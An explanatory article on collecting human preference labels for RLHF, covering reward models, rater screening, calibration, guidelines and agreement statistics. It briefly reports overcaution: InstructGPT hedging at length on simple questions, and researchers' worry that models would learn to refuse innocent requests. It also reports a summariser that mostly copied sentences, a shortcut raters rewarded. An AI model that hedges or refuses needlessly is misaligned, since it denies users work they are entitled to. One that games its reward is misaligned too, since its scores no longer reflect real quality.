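# Human preference labels for RLHF: training raters, gold-standard items and control of drift

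## What preference labels are and who produces them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model towards the kind of answer people choose. Raters, the people paid to make these choices, are also called labelers, annotators and crowdworkers, among other names.

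*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces RLHF to earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where human choices between pieces of behaviour replaced a written scoring rule. Language needs such a substitute even more, since nobody can write a formula for whether a reply is funny. The standard reference is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how RLHF was used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

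### One comparison from start to finish

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asks two chatbots to "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem is in neat rhymed couplets about finding new joys every day. The other is looser and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. In actual RLHF, both answers usually come from the model being trained, which researchers call the policy. It can answer the same prompt differently because it picks its words partly at random.

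A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The interface determines how much the rater can express. Some use a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, while Anthropic's early Claude work used eight points and no middle, so raters had to favor one answer. According to Lambert, most teams then discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer the rater preferred. Each choice becomes a row with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The rater's identity and the time are worth storing too, because nobody can check a rater's record later without them.

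Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per sitting by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, however, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in training.

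The reward model is the next step. It is itself a language model, with the last layer removed so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. To get from choices to numbers it needs an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

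$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the rhymed poem 1.2 and the looser one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model expects 69 raters in 100 to choose the rhymed poem. Only the difference matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

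Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater had chosen the rhymed poem, the penalty would have been $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. The rater chose the other one, so it is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and the update moves the two scores closer together. Labels to which the model assigned a low probability therefore cause larger updates, whether they reflect an unusual taste or a misclick.

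Finally the policy trains against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the policy maximises is roughly

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

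where $\pi$ is the policy now, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model it began as, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying from that starting point. The second term is there because a policy that strays too far tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

Raters review nothing during this stage, which OpenAI ran on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The rater's choice between the goldfish poems affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, mostly on prompts unrelated to goldfish. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

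### Why a differing label need not be wrong

A "cat" label on a photograph is usually right or wrong, and a second look shows which, but no such fact settles which of two poems a rater should prefer. Suppose 60 of every 100 careful raters would choose a rhymed poem over an unrhymed one. A single label is one draw from that population, so 40 times in 100 it will favor the less popular poem even though nobody made a mistake. Two careful raters picked at random agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, barely above the 0.5 expected if each flipped a coin.

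When 60 per cent of labels favour one answer over another, the Bradley–Terry model, given enough labels, learns a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which reproduces the 60 per cent. But it assigns each answer a single reward for everybody, so it learns the same difference whether each person is mildly torn or the population is split into two camps that are each certain.

A rater may not have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the standard pipeline: that each person has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Critics have mostly challenged the third. The paper questions the first two and argues that labels range from strong signal to none, with weak preferences in between that the way of asking helps create.

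In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties and treat each judgment as an independent draw, a person with an 80 per cent chance of favouring one particular answer in each pair would be equally consistent ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be ten points away. Still, the researchers found the choices marked "slightly better" so inconsistent that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

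So when a label differs from the expected one, at least four things may have happened, and they leave the same row in the data. Take a rater who chose the looser poem:

- The rater was careless, and clicked after two seconds without reading.
- The rater misunderstood the task, perhaps taking "better" to mean "less like a greeting card" when the instructions asked for whatever a typical user would enjoy.
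- The rater read both poems with care and likes loose verse.
- The rater's criteria changed. In March this person would have picked the rhymes, but after three months of cheerful couplets can't stand them. Gradual change of this kind, in one person or a whole workforce while the task stays the same, is rater drift.

Distinguishing carelessness, misunderstanding, taste and drift takes many labels, and even then it is only sometimes possible. Carelessness shows up on easy items as well as hard ones. A misunderstanding clusters on one kind of item and tends to go away once someone explains. A taste, at least a strong one, should persist after the explanation and when the item is repeated. Drift only appears when you compare early labels with late ones.

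A wrong diagnosis is harmful because the remedies conflict. Dropping a careless rater's labels cleans the data, but dropping everyone who likes loose verse only makes it look cleaner, because the remaining raters agree more, and excludes 40 per cent of the population. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more everyday cases, such as a detailed answer that one user wants and another finds too long.

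*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to distinguish error from legitimate disagreement formally. It counts logical inconsistency as error and other variation as legitimate disagreement, which its reward model represents as a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. That is a sensible start, but I doubt logic alone can separate error from disagreement very well.

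 A rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time contradicts nothing and would pass the test.

### Who the raters are

If labels are samples from a population, choosing that population is part of the training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not "human values" in any broad sense. When they trained reward models on labels from four fifths of their raters, accuracy was 72.4 per cent for those raters and only slightly lower, at 69.6 per cent, for the rest. This suggests that one rater can be swapped for another from the same pool, but it gives little evidence about people outside it.

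The least documented raters are the developers' own staff. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which give a few hints. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists data directly from the company's workforce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions data from employees' use of internal model versions. Neither document specifies whether staff compare answers.

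Data vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit raters and sell the finished labels. OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and its researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. In larger purchases, the buyer has less direct contact with the raters. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the labels arrive in batches and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while both sides work out what they want. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that outsiders normally don't see.

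Crowd platforms offer short tasks to a large pool of registered workers, usually with less contact between researcher and rater. The distinction between these platforms and vendors is unclear. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the heading "Crowd workers" for people the company engages through "data work platforms", and lists their tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

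Credentialed specialists are the newest group of raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that place coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists on projects for AI developers. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or about $133 each. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports hourly rates of up to $45 for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist.

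Much of this specialist work involves tasks other than comparison. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former journalist who joined a Mercor project where people wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. The client cancelled the project within days, and Mercor then offered the journalist a job rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

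### Human labels beside other rewards in 2026

That mix of jobs reflects a change in how developers produce rewards. 凤凰网 reported that people in the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs.

Rewards are called verifiable when software can check the result, as with a maths answer or a program. They can even produce preference pairs without a rater. Lambert's example is a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer samples one answer with the lowercase instruction and one without it, then uses a line of code to confirm which answer is all lowercase.

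For work with no such test, developers pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model then judges the answer on each criterion, and the system combines the results into one reward. The reward therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model's judgments. A language model can also replace the human rater and pick the better of two answers, which is the simplest form of AI feedback.

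Each source has a weakness that another can make up for. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque and need labels, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes a machine can check. Combinations are now common, and the paper cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as evidence that large developers use rubrics and programmed checks.

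Developers still use human preference labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic lists preference data used during reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5, and also trains on user feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI discloses less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes experienced professionals who create data about real knowledge work, but does not mention preference labels. The GPT-5.6 system card refers only to information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* judged the company's account of how it acquires data unclear. None of the three EU summaries gives a number of preference labels, so nobody outside these companies can say how much of a current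 model's behaviour depends on them.

With rubrics, people also exercise their judgment earlier, when they write the criteria. Mistakes at that stage affect more of the data, because a badly written criterion distorts the score of every answer the judge applies it to, whereas a rater who misreads the instructions spoils one comparison at a time.

### Where quality control happens

Developers can intervene before, during and after labelling. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, describes interventions at all three stages, with five professional raters and 64,390 pairs of videos.

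Before the main work, the raters independently scored a pilot batch of 200 pairs and then discussed their disagreements, repeating this until their level of agreement stopped changing. This process, called calibration, gets raters to apply the same criteria. Screening tests and written instructions are also part of this stage.

While raters worked, the researchers included hidden check pairs, 5 per cent of the total, to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention. Such pairs are gold-standard items when someone has decided the correct answer beforehand. Other teams show the same rater some items more than once, or include a fixed kind of comparison in every batch to detect drift.

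After the raters finished, the researchers computed agreement statistics on 1,000 randomly sampled pairs. They discarded all data from any rater who failed the hidden checks, and dropped pairs in which neither video reached an acceptable score on every criterion. Such filtering can remove a large share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour.

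## Instructions, screening and calibration of raters

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how an OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using up to 60,000 human labels for each. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

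The instructions partly explain this. The researchers told raters to look for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to mark down information that did not appear in the text. The instructions did not penalise copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate, so a rater who cared about accuracy had good reason to choose the copies. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

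But that did not explain why raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were saving time by mainly checking whether a summary copied sentences from its source, which is very easy to do. They concluded that raters had judged something other than the quality the researchers had in mind, and that the researchers' quality control had missed it. The vendor, Scale AI, had taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected items on which those raters agreed, and tested everyone else against them. If the trusted raters took the same shortcut, other raters who took it would have scored well on the test.

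Some of the apparent rater failure in 2019 may have come from poor reference summaries, at least for news. In OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference, and this time the researchers reread a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 references, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, probably written for readers who had already seen the headline.

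### How OpenAI rebuilt the process

The 2020 project kept the same task but changed how raters learned it. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. This order makes sense because a disagreement between two people who understand the project shows where the instructions need a rule.

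New raters came from Upwork and from two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the rater learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Raters probably learn a lot from the explanation, because a rater who is told only "wrong" has to guess the reason, and may guess that the researchers like short summaries when in fact they had spotted a factual error. Raters who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers stayed on.

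Raters in the main work took the unusual first step of writing down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would have resolved without noticing. It should also have made it harder to use the 2019 shortcut of matching sentences against the post, since raters had not yet seen it.

Training continued after onboarding. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10 to 20 per cent of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the raters. Raters could raise difficult comparisons in a shared chat room or at office hours, and researchers occasionally held one-to-one video calls about disagreements. The researchers also dismissed the weakest performers.

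By the end, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true in 2019. The onboarding was only part of the reason. Raters now chose between two summaries instead of four, and OpenAI had stopped collecting labels while the model was training, a set-up in which it often found bad labels only after the model had learned from them.

The process also takes a lot of researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues, who took over much of it for InstructGPT, kept their team of raters small partly because a small group is easier to communicate with.

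### A confidence threshold for each rater

Raters in the 2020 project recorded their choices on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. People use such scales differently, and a cautious rater's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain". The researchers therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each rater, using comparisons that both they and the rater had judged.

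Let $c$ be the distance of a label from the middle of the scale. In effect, the threshold for rater $i$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$P(\text{label matches the researchers' choice} \mid c \ge t,\ \text{rater } i) \ge 0.8$$

A hypothetical rater uses all four steps on either side of the middle equally often. This rater's labels match the researchers' 58 per cent of the time at one step from the middle, 70 per cent at two, 84 per cent at three and 92 per cent at four. The average across all labels is 76 per cent, which is too low. Excluding the one-step labels raises the average to 82 per cent, so this rater's threshold is two steps. The two-step labels count even though they match only 70 per cent of the time, because the condition applies to the average of all labels at or above the threshold.

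OpenAI chose between reward models by testing them only on labels that met the rater's confidence threshold. It kept the less confident labels in the training data, where they still helped a little. The threshold measures a rater's agreement with the researchers, not reliability in general, so a consistent rater with different taste would get a high threshold or none at all.

### How a guideline settles a hard case

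One comparison from the 2020 project split seven raters four to three. In the post, a Reddit user planning a wedding has to go dress shopping on Friday with their future mother-in-law. The user's mother left years ago, and the user is afraid of crying in the shop and causing offence. The post also discusses the bridal party. The user's best friend lives in another state, and a sister feels entitled to be maid of honour.

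Summary A says the writer has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that the writer expects to cry and offend the mother-in-law. A covers both halves of the post but gets one slightly wrong. The writer is anxious about the trip but never explicitly mentions doubts about trying on dresses. B is accurate but leaves out most of the post.

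The instructions listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Ranking essence above accuracy favours A. Without a ranking, each of the seven raters would have had to make their own, and these might have differed. But the instructions also said that there were no fixed rules for these trade-offs and that raters would learn to make them through practice and feedback, so the three who chose B had not broken a rule.

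A stricter rubric applied to a separate task, in which raters scored each quality from 1 to 7. A summary containing any information that was not in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy, and one that left out an important point would typically get about a 4 for coverage. These rules determine where A and B each lose marks, but not which loss is worse, because the rubric had no formula for combining the scores.

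The guideline for InstructGPT's final evaluations used the opposite default, ranking truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, as medical advice or a loan application would be. Under those rules, the wedding post is low-stakes and "doubts" is a small distortion of "anxiety", so the choice depends on whether A is *much* more helpful. Raters can still disagree about that, but it is a narrower question than which summary is better, and researchers can answer it with a few worked examples.

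Sometimes it is better to change the question raters are asked. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two people may disagree about which flaw is worst and still agree that both flaws are real.

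Guidelines can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty. The finished model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction was part of the cause. If so, better agreement among the raters would have made the problem worse.

### When the instructions change

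When labeling InstructGPT's training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. Training with those priorities would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. The researchers worried that the model might learn to refuse innocent requests, and they left the problem for later work. The resulting model usually did what the user asked even when the result could cause harm, which they called perhaps its greatest limitation.

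A label is therefore right or wrong only relative to the instructions in force when the rater gave it. Suppose a user asks for something mildly dangerous, and one answer complies while the other declines. A good rater should often prefer the compliant answer under the first set of instructions and the refusal under the second. Pooling the two sets of labels would make this rater look inconsistent. The researchers also made smaller changes to the instructions during the project to fix confusing passages, so it makes sense to store the guideline version with every label.

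### InstructGPT's screening test

Before any of this, candidates had to pass a test. OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful content and respond sensibly to it, since InstructGPT's prompts ranged much more widely than summaries of Reddit posts. The test had four parts:

- Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers had flagged the same material and measured agreement.
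- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed some tact. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to assemble a team that covered many areas between them.

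The soft cut-offs were 75 per cent agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third. The fourth part had no score, so the researchers' final selection was partly subjective, although they used anonymised data.

Seventy-five per cent agreement is a demanding standard for rankings. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time, so a typical member of that team might have narrowly failed. The tasks differ, though, and OpenAI may have chosen clearer cases for the test. On a test of 50 independent comparisons, someone whose true agreement rate is 75 per cent would typically score about six points above or below that because of which items happened to come up. This makes a soft cut-off easier to defend than a hard one.

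The flagging and ranking parts also select people who already think like the researchers before training. The writing part tests a skill that is easier to separate from taste, though the researchers graded it too.

### What other organisations have published

The largest developers disclose the least about training raters in their newest documents. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 lists the tasks that its crowd workers do, much as its cards for Claude 3 and Claude 4 did. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and examined how each company hired, selected and prepared raters. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had described their alignment work in detail, and all three did so early on. Chalkidis found nothing further from OpenAI about its raters for GPT-4 and later models. Google mentioned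 considering diversity in some data projects and following a set of good practices. Alibaba's Qwen documents had no information about how raters were hired, selected or prepared.

Secrecy is an obvious explanation. Chalkidis adds that the companies may have had little new to report, that their attention had moved to reasoning and agents, and that AI feedback had replaced much of the human feedback.

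The *PLLuM* project (2025), which developed a family of Polish language models, gave applicants a recruitment task and then required everyone to complete a calibration phase. Raters received individual reports on their errors and discussed edge cases in group debriefings. Prompts on toxic or controversial topics went only to staff of the research institute NASK who had extra training.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a different kind of screening, in which each rater completed ten practice tasks, including some attention tests, and wrote detailed reasons for their preferences. The project grouped raters into queues, and a queue could start the main work only once it had passed at least 85 per cent of its attention tests and at least 85 per cent of its written reasons had been rated medium or high quality. During the main phase, raters explained 28 per cent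 of their choices, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or appeared to have used AI to write them. Neither threshold requires raters to share the researchers' preferences, which suits a dataset meant to capture a variety of preferences. A queue can average 85 per cent and still include a careless rater, so the later audits were needed too.

NVIDIA relied more on credentials. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. The guidelines had rules for each area. For example, code raters checked whether comments made the code readable, and raters of other languages marked down answers written in the wrong language. Raters could search the internet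 but could not use a language model. At least three raters judged each item, and each justified their choice in a sentence or two.

With a large workforce, vendors do much of the training, and this may have affected the labels. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, whose labels clustered at "better" for one response or the other. Labels from the multilingual raters, managed by Translated, clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection, ShareGPT. But the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, and their labels resemble the rest of Scale AI's. This somewhat favours the vendor explanation, although the better response may be easier to identify in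 coding tasks.

Among the older documents, Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes tests of grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and the grading of answers. Chalkidis points out that these tests were for people who wrote example answers and may not have applied to preference raters. Anthropic's 2022 project was the least strict. It recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on the crowd platform Mechanical Turk, picked the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, in the hope of getting more varied data.

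### What calibration and practice change

Calibration can greatly increase agreement between raters. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two people scored how well AI answers respected particular users' preferences. Their agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.72 after calibration, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. With only 44 pairs of scores, the plausible range for the second figure is 0.52 to 0.87. According to the paper, these are not held-out results, so they do not show how well the two would agree on new material.

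A better test is to give the finished guideline to people who did not help develop it. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, had two people label a pilot set independently, revised the guideline where they disagreed, and repeated this until agreement was stable. Their agreement was 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism on a similar scale. Two people who had not helped develop the guideline then labelled 10 per cent of the data, and their agreement was 0.90 and 0.78. Evidently the written guideline conveyed the criteria even to people who had missed the discussions. However, these labels were scores for an evaluation, and logic is probably easier to define than a preference between two poems.

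Raters also change by doing the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 people who labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each dialogue, and described the influencer's intentions and the likely consequences. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, attended a calibration session, labelled about 175 other dialogues, and then labelled the original 30 again from scratch. The researchers used no dialogues as examples in the calibration session, to avoid steering particular judgments.

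The second time, average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and raters' certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5. The experts listed 3.3 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.3, while the other raters barely changed on that measure. On average, raters kept only 65 per cent of their original labels for each technique. They often replaced a vague category such as "liking" with a more specific one.

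It is harder to show that the new labels were better, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Agreement between raters rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. The researchers therefore gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and tested it on the main set. Its overlap with the human labels was 0.521 using the early labels and 0.536 using the late ones. A smaller model also did slightly better when fine-tuned on the late labels. This suggests real learning, but the same raters labelled the main set, so the late labels may just have been closer to the habits the raters had formed by then.

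Another weakness of the design is that every rater saw the same 30 dialogues twice. People read a familiar text faster and may notice more in it, whether or not they have become better at the task. A comparison group that skipped the 175 dialogues in between would have helped to separate familiarity from improvement. The rise in certainty is especially suspect, because raters grew more confident but agreed with each other hardly any more than before. The training would have looked clearly successful to a project that judged it by raters' confidence.

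Projects that collect preference labels should treat a rater's early work with some care, perhaps by giving new raters a longer practice period or having them redo their first batch. Learning and unwanted changes in criteria can look alike in the data, a problem discussed later under drift.

### Does calibration copy the researchers' taste?

If researchers write the rules, explain their own choices and keep the raters who agree with them, the labels may indirectly reflect the researchers' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues partly concede this, noting that they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about edge cases.

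In the 2020 project, researchers working alone agreed with each other 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Some of that gain must have come from one person pointing out an error the other had missed, but some may have come from two people settling on a convention. The agreement rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

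The best available evidence against the objection comes from a second group of InstructGPT raters. OpenAI hired them through the same vendors but did not give them a screening test or use their labels for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters, and agreed with each other slightly more often (77 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the screened raters). Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore does not appear to explain the raters' consistency or their preference for InstructGPT.

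This is reassuring about large differences in quality. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, and a rater hardly needs to share OpenAI's taste to prefer an answer that does. Taste matters more in close comparisons, such as the one about the wedding, and a win rate against GPT-3 includes few of those. The second group also came from the same labour pool and skipped only the screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the influence of the instructions. The reward models' success with left-out raters doesn't resolve this either, because everyone in that experiment had passed the screening. A better test would be to give half of a new group only the instructions and the other half the full onboarding, then compare their choices on close pairs.

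Another response is to calibrate raters only on questions that have a right answer. For *TasteRoute* (2026), a system that picks a video generator to suit each user, nine raters attended a meeting about the interface and the rubric, where they learned, for example, what a text artifact looks like. The researchers left aesthetic preference out because they wanted to measure it. Raters first judged whether each video was acceptable and then ranked the videos by how much they liked them. The judgment of acceptability was also personal, so one rater could rank a video that another had rejected.

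That works well when the product adapts to each user. A developer training a single reward model for everyone has to combine different tastes, and without calibration, that decision falls to whichever raters were hired. Training can teach raters to notice that Summary A misreports the wedding post. Whether a fuller summary with one mistake is better than a thin, accurate one is a policy choice. If the researchers have already made that choice, they should put it in the instructions, where other people can read it and object.

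## Measuring how far raters agree

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, and two raters made the same choice 46 per cent of the time. Raters in OpenAI's 2020 project agreed 72 per cent of the time, but they chose between only two summaries. Two raters guessing at random would agree half the time with two summaries and a quarter of the time with four. Any claim about how much the raters improved has to allow for this difference, and statisticians disagree about how to do that.

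### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, raw agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs who give the same label, and the figure for a dataset is the average over its items. The seven raters who split four to three over the wedding summaries form 21 pairs, of which 9 match (6 among the four, 3 among the three), so raw agreement on that item is 43 per cent.

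Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, rescales raw agreement so that 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, defines it as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $P_e$, imagine that both raters keep their usual mix of labels but hand them out without looking at the items. If there are two labels, and the raters use the first of them for shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, then $P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

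If two raters each choose answer A half the time and agree on 72 of 100 comparisons, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $(0.72 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.44$. With four equally popular options $P_e$ is 0.25, so the 46 per cent agreement from 2019 gives a kappa of 0.28. The gap between the two projects shrinks but doesn't disappear. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the best of four similar summaries is harder to spot than the better of two, and correcting for guessing doesn't remove that difference in difficulty.

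### The same agreement with lopsided labels

Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as harmful or harmless. Each marks 80 as harmless, and they again agree on 72. They both choose "harmless" for 66 answers and "harmful" for 6, and disagree on the other 28. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 68, so kappa is only $(0.72 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.13.

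Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but it looks less paradoxical if we consider only the answers flagged as harmful. The second rater flagged just 6 of the 20 answers that the first rater flagged, and random flagging would have caught 4. The 72 per cent agreement hides this problem, which should worry a developer who wants to find harmful answers.

Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it for $K$ labels as

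$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the average share of items to which the raters give label $k$. This term never exceeds 0.5. With two labels it reduces to $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which in the example is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, so AC1 is $(0.72 - 0.32)/(1 - 0.32)$, or about 0.59.

| | Labels split 50–50 | Labels split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 72% | 72% |
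| Chance term in kappa | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Chance term in AC1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

When raters agree equally often but their labels become more lopsided, kappa falls and AC1 rises. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as if the rater had assigned it at random, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises. Kraemer and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, reply that high reliability is always hard to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement. It follows from an assumed model of how raters would behave, so AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it.

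AC1 is poor at detecting inattentive raters when one label is rare, which supports its critics. In an extreme case, two raters ignore the answers and independently click "harmless" at random 95 per cent of the time. They agree on 90.5 per cent of items, but only by chance. Their kappa is correctly 0, while their AC1 is about 0.90.

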